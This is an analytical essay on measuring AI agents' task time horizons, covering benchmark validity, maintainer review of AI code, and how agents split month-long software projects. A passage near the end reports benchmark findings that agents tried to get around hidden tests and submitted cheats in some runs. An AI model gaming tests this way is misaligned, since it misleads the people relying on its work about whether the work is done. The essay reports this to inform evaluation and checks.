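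Raising the limit also made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper, which shortened the doubling time by more than a third. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. A limit that hardly affected older models can therefore hold back newer ones and make progress look slower than it is.

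Token budgets can affect measured doubling times, so comparisons between studies need care. In its 2025 paper, METR gave models enough tokens for their scores to level off, so token limits should have affected its original trend less. In AISI's tests, extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

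### When a horizon means nothing

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether o1 could do it, even though the skills involved seem close to those in METR's tasks. METR concluded that a "task value horizon", the price at which a model completes half the jobs, would probably be meaningless even though it could be calculated. It recommends reporting the share of the money a model earns, or its average score, instead.

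A time horizon is meaningful only if the success rate falls clearly as tasks get longer. Otherwise the fitted curve is nearly flat, and a small change in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The next table shows the horizon of a hypothetical agent that succeeds on either 60% or 70% of one-hour tasks.

| Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by | Horizon if the agent passes 60% of one-hour tasks | Horizon if it passes 70% |
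|---|---|---|
| 1.82 (typical of METR's tasks) | 1.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 1.28 (METR's minimum) | 3.1 hours | 11 hours |
| 1.05 | 320 hours | 170,000 hours |

In the bottom row, ten percentage points separate a horizon of two work-months from one of 85 work-years. Neither number would measure what the agent can do. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if the factor is below 1.28 for more than half of the models.

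Questions about videos fail this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR suspected that long videos might contain more irrelevant footage, so it ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. The length of the relevant parts also made little or no difference to accuracy.

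This is probably because questions about longer videos don't require more steps. A question about an hour-long film may depend on two or three moments, just like a question about a short clip. A person can also skip ahead in a video, so its length is a poor estimate of how long they need to answer.

The link between how long a task takes people and how often models succeed at it can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time predicted the success of older models fairly well, but the best models did almost as well on the slow questions as on the quick ones. A benchmark can therefore give meaningful time horizons for one generation of models but not for the next.

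### What carries over to other tasks

Three of the datasets include Claude Opus 4.6, which makes it useful for comparing them. The last column extends each trend from the model's release in February 2026 to a time horizon of one work-month.

| Tasks | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a work-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 38 hours | 4.8 months | December 2026 |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 12 hours | 4.3 months | June 2027 |
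| Cybersecurity (Lyptus) | 3 hours | 5.7 months | November 2028 |

The dates are almost two years apart, mostly because the starting horizons differ. If all three horizons doubled every 4.8 months, the dates would be 17 or 18 months apart. If all three started at 12 hours and kept their own doubling times, the dates would be about five months apart.

The growth rate therefore carries over from one dataset to another much better than the level does, partly because a constant error in the human times affects only the level. In SWE-bench Verified, the error depended on task length, and the growth rate did not carry over.

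The agreement on growth is also weaker evidence than the number of datasets suggests. Most of the estimates cover models from the same few companies, on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They make it unlikely that the rapid growth is a quirk of METR's task suite, but they can't show how fast horizons are growing on work that is harder to check. METR doesn't know whether horizons on benchmarks and real work differ by a constant factor or grow at different rates.

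## Do benchmark tasks represent real software engineering?

Nearly all the tasks behind these trends are self-contained, clearly specified, and scored automatically. But a month of an engineer's work requires knowing the codebase and its history, deciding what is worth doing when nobody has spelled it out, and writing code that colleagues will accept. If agents are much worse at those parts of the job, they could reach a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks well before they can do a month of real work.

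METR supplied much of this objection itself. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with people or other agents.
- Hardly any task requires careful use of a limited resource.
- Hardly any task punishes a single mistake, partly because such tasks make human baselines more expensive.
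- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the agent changes them.

Witkin quotes this list to criticize METR, and argues that nobody can learn from such "contrived" tasks whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

It is also unclear what population of tasks METR's suite should represent. After enlarging the suite in January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so the new suite measured something slightly different from the old one. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the selection may be biased because METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Agents may master such tasks sooner than they would a random sample of engineering work.

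### How much does messiness matter?

METR tried to measure the effect of these differences by giving each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score. A task gets one point for each feature it has from a list of 16, such as an environment that changes on its own, mistakes the agent cannot undo, scoring rules missing from the instructions, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

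When two tasks took people equally long, agents tended to do worse on the messier one. Each extra point of messiness lowered their success rate by about 8 percentage points. On a success curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, making a task about one and a half times as long would produce the same drop, from 50% to 42%.

A research paper would be 6 to 12 points messier than METR's average task. If each point shortened the horizon by the same factor, the horizon for work that messy would be 9 to 90 times shorter. If horizons double every 3.6 months, such work would reach a one-month horizon 11 to 23 months later than the average task. This is only a rough guide to the possible size of the problem, because METR had no tasks that messy.

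Messiness did not visibly slow improvement, however. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half.

Witkin points instead to the low success rate on the messier half of the tasks, where no model got above 30%, and thinks METR should have made that its main result. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer. Success on the short messy ones had risen by 40 points, so length probably explains much of the low overall rate.

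METR's comparison can rule out stagnation on the messier half of the tasks, but not much more. METR split about 100 tasks by both messiness and length. In a group of 25 tasks, chance typically moves a success rate near 50% by about 10 percentage points, so progress on messy tasks could have been a quarter slower without showing up in the comparison. METR also chose messiness features that it expected to trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect of messiness on those models and make the messiness scores less useful for later ones.

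Making a task messier for people can help an AI agent. One METR task asked for a fact from "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of nested folders. In a messier version, METR used random numbers as folder names, gave the files names like "final", and didn't say which report to look in. People took 53 minutes on this version, up from 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of runs, up from 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file was named "ARA report", and guessed. Without those words in its instructions, it searched more broadly.

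### How much does knowing the project matter?

Most engineers work on code they already know. The experiment in which METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors from its pool of baseliners shows what difference this can make. The work consisted of five recent issues from METR's own data analysis code. Agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same issues. Maintainers scored the solutions by hand from 0 to 1, as if reviewing a colleague's work. METR split one issue into two tasks, which made six, and got times from both groups for four of them:

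| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Average score of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing folder in a data pipeline | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | 0.88 |
| Part of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | 0 |
| Correct the weighting in a bootstrap | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

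The lowest ratio comes from the bootstrap task, where the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it, so the ratio for finished work would be higher.

The task of adding comments illustrates why the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A five-minute task should have been easy for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, but the three agents failed all of about 30 attempts. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the larger codebase.

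At these ratios, a maintainer could do 167 hours of a newcomer's work in 9 to 33 hours, so an agent with a one-month horizon on METR's scale would replace about one to four days of work by someone who knows the code. The 27-hour horizon from November 2026 becomes 1.5 to 5.5 hours of a maintainer's time. These ratios give the delay of 8 to 15 months, calculated earlier, in reaching a one-month horizon measured in maintainer time.

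The times in the table fit another explanation at least as well. Each contractor needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainer, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. Perhaps a newcomer spends about 80 minutes getting to know the project and then works at nearly the maintainer's speed. That would greatly lengthen the work on a five-minute issue but barely affect a month-long project.

A bigger project takes longer to learn, but even if a newcomer spent a month learning the code before doing a month of work, the ratio would be only two. That is one doubling, which would delay the date by 3.6 months, to late December 2027.

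Data from four small issues can't show which explanation is right for long projects. One of METR's issues took a maintainer almost four hours, but METR has no contractor's time to compare it with. A newcomer seems more likely to lose time learning the codebase at first than to stay 18 times slower for months, so the delay from missing context is probably closer to 4 months than to 15.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

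METR's suite uses algorithmic scoring, which checks automatically whether a solution is correct, for example by running tests. In holistic scoring, a human expert decides whether to accept the solution as finished work.

In 2025, METR compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The original human solutions changed over 500 lines of code on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR staff then reviewed its code and found no solution that a project could merge into its main version without further work. The code often did its main job but included too few tests, poor documentation or other quality problems.

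That comparison covered only one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects whose issues make up SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which were which. It asked them to review as usual but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

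Experts disagree about which solutions to accept. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human solutions, although all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. By this adjusted measure, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. The models' adjusted success rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

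Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human solutions met that standard, but the models' scores were still about half their benchmark scores.

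METR then calculated time horizons from both kinds of result:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR describes the difference for Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold. The individual figures are imprecise because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and several of these horizons fall at lengths where there is little data.

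Rejecting half the solutions shortens the horizon by much more than half. Suppose maintainers accept a fixed share of the solutions that pass the tests, however long the task. If they accept 70%, an agent needs to pass the tests 71% of the time to have a 50% chance of acceptance (0.5 / 0.7), and it can only do that on shorter tasks. The next table uses the same success curve as before, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

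| Share of passing solutions accepted | Pass rate needed | 50% horizon becomes shorter by | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 1.3 times | 1 month |
| 70% | 71% | 2.9 times | 5.5 months |
| 60% | 83% | 6.5 times | 10 months |
| 50% | 100% | no horizon left | never arrives |

If maintainers accept only half of the passing solutions, the agent has at most an even chance of producing an accepted solution, however short the task. Small improvements in code quality therefore matter a great deal. Raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 70% would bring the forecast date forward by about four months.

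The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems. Newer models had already made progress, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

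Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote the tests in open-source projects to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR checked for overly strict tests by showing maintainers some solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of those issues. At least on these three projects, the tests were too lenient far more often than too strict.

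### What about work that a computer can't check?

A maintainer can review a small code change in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether someone chose the right design for a system or the right question to research.

Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that agents without clear feedback often could not tell whether their solution was correct. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when each attempt to gather information was costly. In a sample of 32 failed runs by o1, half ended because the agent gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it. Agents also tended to guess instead of looking things up. On one task, the instructions mentioned a file documenting a piece of software, but agents typically read it only after their guesses produced an error.

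METR's November 2026 evaluation included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

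These results are hard to compare with a time horizon. If every design fails, METR knows that the models' success rate is low but not how far they are from success. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are still improving at hard-to-score tasks like these, as well as at coding and optimisation tasks, where models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Training probably explains much of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a lab needs to score a very large number of attempts, which is easy if a program can do it. A million dollars buys a million attempts at a dollar each, but only a hundred if each attempt requires a $10,000 experiment. Labs can therefore give models much less practice at work with slow or expensive feedback.

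This also makes it hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate models' real-world performance. Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and labs train extensively on such tasks. This training can raise a model's score on METR's suite even if the model has never seen METR's tasks or their solutions. The model really can do the tasks, but its ability may not extend to work that labs can't score automatically. To avoid the overestimate altogether, METR would need tasks more realistic than the labs' training environments, and Kwa considers that hard to achieve.

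If this advantage stayed the same size, it would make every horizon too long by a similar factor. But labs have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, so the advantage may have grown. If none of the acceleration that Epoch AI found carried over to hard-to-check work, the horizon for that work would still be growing about 3.4-fold a year, compared with tenfold on METR's tasks. The ratio between the two horizons would then almost triple every year.

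### Do agents save experienced developers time?

Researchers can avoid choosing representative tasks by letting developers bring their own. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

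The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now finds it slightly less surprising because maintainers reject many solutions that pass the tests.

The time spent reviewing also helps explain it. In METR's experiment with its own code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution. Suppose a maintainer can fix an issue in 5 minutes and accepts half of an agent's solutions. Reviewing the agent's attempt first, and fixing the issue by hand if necessary, takes 3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6 minutes on average, so the agent slows the maintainer down even though it succeeds half the time. Simple issues usually take less than 3.5 minutes to review, so this example is unfavourable to the agent, but it shows why experts gain less from an agent than newcomers do.

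The 19% figure describes early-2025 tools and is now mainly of historical interest. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR has since explored other kinds of evidence, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

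METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes another way to avoid these problems. METR randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so no one had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model (training it further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

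This is good evidence that better models help people as well as agents working alone. It is weaker evidence about messy work, because the task resembles one in RE-Bench and a computer can measure the result.

### Does the gap only delay the trend?

METR's defenders can accept most of this evidence and still expect agents to soon complete real work that takes humans a month. A constant gap between benchmark tasks and real work would delay the trend without slowing it, as would a constant error in the human completion times.

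The sevenfold difference METR found for Sonnet 4.5 gives an idea of the delay. If it also applied to the 27-hour horizon, agents could currently complete tasks of just under four hours to a standard maintainers would accept. They would be 5.4 doublings from a work-month, instead of 2.6.

If the gap grows with task length, horizons on real work also grow more slowly. For example, if the gap widens by 15% each time the horizon on METR's tasks doubles, the horizon for acceptable work grows only 1.74-fold (2 / 1.15) every 3.6 months, a doubling time of 4.5 months. The last row of the table shows the case where the horizon for acceptable work has instead kept to the long-run pace of 2019 to early 2025.

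| Gap between METR's tasks and acceptable work | Doubling time for acceptable work | Month of acceptable work | Gap by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 7 times | 3.6 months | July 2028 | 7 times |
| Widens by 15% per doubling | 4.5 months | December 2028 | 18 times |
| Widens because of slower growth on acceptable work | 207 days | December 2029 | 200 times |

A constant gap delays the September 2027 date by ten months, but a growing gap can delay it by more than two years, even if it is no larger today.

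METR's messiness scores support a constant gap, since success rose equally on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks. But even the messier half was much tidier than most long projects. The experiment with METR's own code suggests that not knowing a project might even be less of a disadvantage on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times barely change the doubling time, but accurate timings would not make the tasks more realistic.

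The maintainers' decisions suggest the opposite. The models' adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. Over the roughly 15 months between the oldest model and the newest, the time horizon grew about twelvefold when measured by the tests but only fourfold when measured by the maintainers' decisions. Those figures imply doubling times of about 4 and 7.5 months.

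METR warns against relying on this comparison. When it left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference in yearly improvement fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time based on maintainers' decisions ranges from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer than the doubling time based on tests.

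Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work also suggests that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80%-success horizon on its own internal tasks grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The comparison is indirect and covers only four months, but together with the maintainers' decisions, it makes a growing gap somewhat more likely than a constant one. Nobody has measured that growth well enough to say whether it would add five months or a year and a half to the ten-month delay.

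## Can a month-long project be split into tasks that agents already handle?

The gap between benchmark tasks and real work pushes the forecast date back, but decomposition could bring it forward. Decomposition means splitting a project into smaller tasks that separate workers or agents complete and then combine. If a 160-hour project were just twenty 8-hour tasks, agents would need an 8-hour horizon to complete it instead of a 160-hour one. The difference is 4.3 doublings, or almost 16 months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

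METR's task suite can't show how much splitting a project into shorter tasks would help, because METR excludes tasks that split trivially into independent parts. Its examples include solving a thousand one-hour maths problems and searching ten million words of text for a few facts, since many people could each search a part. Most month-long projects are harder to split than such a search but easier to split than a long debugging session. For example, different engineers can build the checkout and the stock management of an online shop, but only after someone has decided how the two fit together.

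### Does work get easier to divide as it gets longer?

Cotra argued in March 2026 that longer projects are easier to split. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what came before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but its parts keep affecting each other, so one person would probably still finish it fastest. On a month-long project, even an engineer working alone may benefit from a written design and a list of separate jobs, and a team could finish sooner. Projects that take several person-years nearly always can and should be divided. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are made up of tasks that take a few weeks each.

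In the extreme version of this view, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and good records would replace any one agent's memory of the whole. If "consistently" means 80% success, and the 80% horizon stays one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, agents would need a 50% horizon of 400 hours. At the latest pace, they would reach that in January 2028, four months after the 50% horizon reaches a work-month. Splitting up the work would therefore do little to hasten the automation of one-month projects, but it would make much longer projects possible only a few months later.

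Cotra doubts that the extreme version will fully work. Human teams benefit a lot when everyone understands the whole project, and written task lists never capture all of that understanding. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

That estimate limits how much sooner decomposition could let agents complete a project. If dividing a project takes a third as long as the project, and the dividing can't itself be split up, then agents need a horizon of a third of the project's length. They would reach it log₂ 3, or 1.6, doublings earlier, which is just under six months. For a one-month project, the dividing would take 56 hours, and the 50% horizon would be long enough in March 2027 instead of September. The real gain is probably smaller, because by Cotra's own argument shorter projects are harder to divide. But agents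 can cheaply do far more documentation and task-tracking than a human team would put up with.

Tom Cunningham, Cotra's colleague at METR, proposed measuring tasks in "team time", the calendar time a large team needs, instead of "solo time", the time one person needs alone. The post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, explains his idea that team time may be closer to a task's real difficulty. The two have been almost the same on METR's tasks, which mostly ranged from one second to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly on longer tasks.

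Suppose a large team needs 40 hours for a project that would take one person 160 hours, and 100 hours for one that would take one person 1,600. If the horizon in team time doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from 40 to 100 hours in under five months. Over the same period the horizon in solo time grows tenfold, which would take a year if it doubled every 3.6 months. Horizons are usually measured in solo time, so they would appear to grow faster than exponentially.

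Cotra thought this might begin in the spring of 2026. METR's November measurements show no obvious sign of it, but they are a weak test. A 27-hour horizon is only a little beyond the range in which team time and solo time agree, and METR excludes the tasks that are easiest to divide.

### An invented 160-hour project

Suppose a project would take one engineer 160 hours, but the engineer instead divides it into equal pieces for agents with a 27-hour horizon. Each piece connects to three others. The engineer spends an hour specifying each piece and an hour making each connection work. A perfect check finds the failed pieces, which the engineer redoes by hand. The success rates come from the same curve as before, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

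| Pieces | Success rate per piece | Hours specifying | Hours connecting | Hours redoing failures | Engineer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 160 hours | 18% | 1 | 0 | 132 | 133 |
| 4 of 40 hours | 42% | 4 | 6 | 93 | 103 |
| 10 of 16 hours | 61% | 10 | 15 | 62 | 87 |
| 20 of 8 hours | 74% | 20 | 30 | 42 | 92 |
| 40 of 4 hours | 84% | 40 | 60 | 26 | 126 |

Splitting the project into ten pieces saves the engineer 73 hours. With forty pieces, the agents fail less often, but the engineer spends 100 hours specifying and connecting them. If each connection took three hours instead of one, four pieces would be the best of these options and would save only 45 hours. If every piece connected to every other, twenty pieces would need 190 connections, which would take longer than the whole project. But if agents could also do the specifying and connecting, the engineer would only have to redo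 the pieces that failed, and smaller pieces would always be better.

The example depends most on the assumption that the check is perfect. Without any check, all twenty 8-hour pieces have to be right the first time. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.74²⁰, or about 0.2%. The engineer would do better to give an agent the whole project at once, which has an 18% chance of success. The next table shows what happens when a check finds only some of the failed pieces.

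| Share of failed pieces found | Chance that no fault remains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Failures within one project are probably correlated, since an agent that gets one piece wrong is likely to struggle with similar ones. That makes complete success more likely than the table's figures, but it also makes simple retries less useful, as with the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. A check that misses one failure in ten still leaves a large risk when a project has many pieces.

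### Four projects built by agents

In 2026, agents wrote several programs that would have taken human teams many months. Four of them are unusually well documented:

| Project | Size | Time and AI cost | Who divided the work | What the agents could check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 100,000 lines | Two weeks, $20,000 | The agents, each choosing its own tasks | Test suites and an existing compiler |
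| Web browser (Cursor) | Over 1 million lines | About a week | Planning agents | Web standards and reference screenshots |
| Bun, moved from Zig to Rust | 535,000 lines of old code | 11 days, $165,000 | One engineer, mostly by file and by failing test | The old version and its tests |
| GitHub's Copilot agent software, moved to Rust | Over 800,000 lines of new code | 14.5 weeks | GitHub's engineers | The old version and automated tests |

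All four accounts come from companies that sell coding agents and have little reason to publicise failed attempts. The projects therefore show what is possible but not how often such attempts succeed.

A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch, without internet access. No agent managed the others. Each claimed a task by creating a text file, did the task, merged its changes with the other agents' work, and started again in a new session with no memory of the last. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the working environment, because agents given an imperfect test would solve the wrong problem.

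While hundreds of tests were failing, the agents could divide the work easily by each taking a different one. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one big task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini wrote a test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC, an established compiler. If the kernel broke, the fault was in that selection, so the agents could look for different bugs in different files. The job could now be split because a person had found a way to test its parts separately.

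The agents still reached a limit, where new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining weaknesses, with little success. The compiler's output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations switched off. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison summarises a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who considered the result a competent textbook implementation. Lattner concluded that design and the long-term care of a project become more important as AI automates coding.

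**The browser.** Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also began with agents that organised themselves. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents locked tasks to stop others from taking them, then held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. Without locks, agents avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had some agents plan while others worked on one task at a time, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent for quality control and resolving conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

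Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents worked on the browser at once at the peak. Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not steer it. The agents were allowed to break things briefly, because requiring every change to work perfectly would have slowed them all down. The browser, which Lin never intended for real use, could display Wikipedia and CNN slowly, but its JavaScript was switched off because the agents hadn't finished it.

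A count of a million lines of code can overstate how much progress a project made. In response to Cursor's project, one developer working with a single agent built a simpler browser in three days. It has 20,000 lines and displays pages without any outside Rust libraries. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) found it really impressive.

The port of Bun to Rust is the best evidence that splitting up a project can take agents far beyond their measured horizon. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Rust is a language that prevents many memory errors. Bun's creator estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the port. That is about 6,000 hours, or 350 times the longest horizon METR had measured for any model released by April 2026. But the old code had 1,448 files, so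 the average is only about four hours per file.

Before the agents translated anything, Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out how to turn common Zig patterns into Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. More agents then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory and recorded this in a shared table. Sumner tested the process on three files before starting the rest. At the peak, about 64 agents were running at once. For every change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning.

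The translation took two days, and at first none of it worked. Agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Next, they worked through Bun's existing tests, which didn't need to be changed to check the Rust version because they are written in a third language. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

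Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something kept going wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents were undoing each other's unsaved work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, agents began writing long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Sumner also checked that the tests were really running before merging the code. The new version still broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed all of them.

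**GitHub's agent software.** GitHub moved its code gradually, unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub lacked the resources for a rewrite of this size before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the old and new code worked together throughout, so GitHub could keep releasing updates. The work went through automated tests and human review in 128 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for merging), averaging over 6,000 lines each.

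### What happens without a supervisor?

In these projects, people spent days or weeks adjusting the process or building the tests. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents do on long projects when nobody helps them. It tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The tasks included writing a C compiler, translating the Kubernetes server software from one programming language to another, and building copies of Slack and Excel. Each combination attempted every task five times. In June 2026, none succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

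That result is no worse than METR's trend would predict. On the success curve used above, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 42% of 40-hour tasks and 9% of 400-hour tasks, and the best models in June probably had horizons shorter than 27 hours. But the agents were free to divide the tasks. If projects of this length were easy to split, and agents were good at splitting them, the agents should have done much better than the curve predicts.

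The time limits weaken this evidence. Agents had between two and ten hours per task and didn't know how long they had. They used 27 million tokens on average, while building Carlini's compiler took over two billion, about 80 times as many. In a sample of 526 failures, 31% happened because the agent ran out of time. A fair test of decomposition would give teams of agents days to work.

More time alone would not fix the agents' poor testing. In all but two of the 526 failures, Desai and colleagues found signs that the agent had not checked its work properly. Most tasks came with some visible tests, but the final tests were hidden and stricter. Bun's agents, by contrast, had unlimited use of the tests that determined whether their work was finished.

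Agents also tried to cheat. In 13.8% of runs they appeared to try to get around the tests, and in 10.2% they submitted the result. The benchmark's defences caught every case the researchers identified, but others may have left no trace. GPT-5.5 submitted a clear cheat in 26% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. If these rates applied to each piece of a 20-piece project, the chance of at least one cheat would be over 99% with GPT-5.5 and about 10% with Opus 4.7. Agents may cheat less on smaller pieces, but anyone who gives them many pieces needs checks that they can't easily get around.

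Newer models would probably score higher. At METR's latest rate, horizons would have almost tripled since June. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a more recent benchmark with 34 very long tasks and runs of up to 20 hours. Its main score is an average of partial scores, so an agent could get 50% without finishing any task. The score is therefore useful for tracking progress but hard to compare with a time horizon.

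### Is the same step harder inside a longer task?

Zhao's experiments with two small open models suggest that a step is harder as part of a long project than on its own, which the arithmetic of decomposition doesn't account for. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the models calculated a chain of numbers in which each result depended on the one before. In the first experiment, one model got the first 24 numbers right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to 48 numbers.

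The errors were concentrated near the end of the shared part. In a second experiment, the model made a mistake in steps 19 to 24 about 2% of the time when those were the last steps, and 13% of the time when the chain continued past them. The other model did worse still on longer chains, and its accuracy on the first 48 numbers fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 numbers.

A further experiment on the first model separated the possible causes. Accuracy on the first 24 steps fell by 9.5 points. Giving the model longer lists of input numbers lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, even when it had to use only the first half of each list. Asking it to use more of the numbers in its calculations lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. An extra sentence in some of the prompts accounts for the remaining difference.

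This is evidence against treating a long task as the sum of its steps, but it also supports dividing the work, because an agent that receives only the information for its own part avoids most of the penalty. Carlini's fresh sessions and Sumner's separate reviewers limited each agent's information in a similar way.

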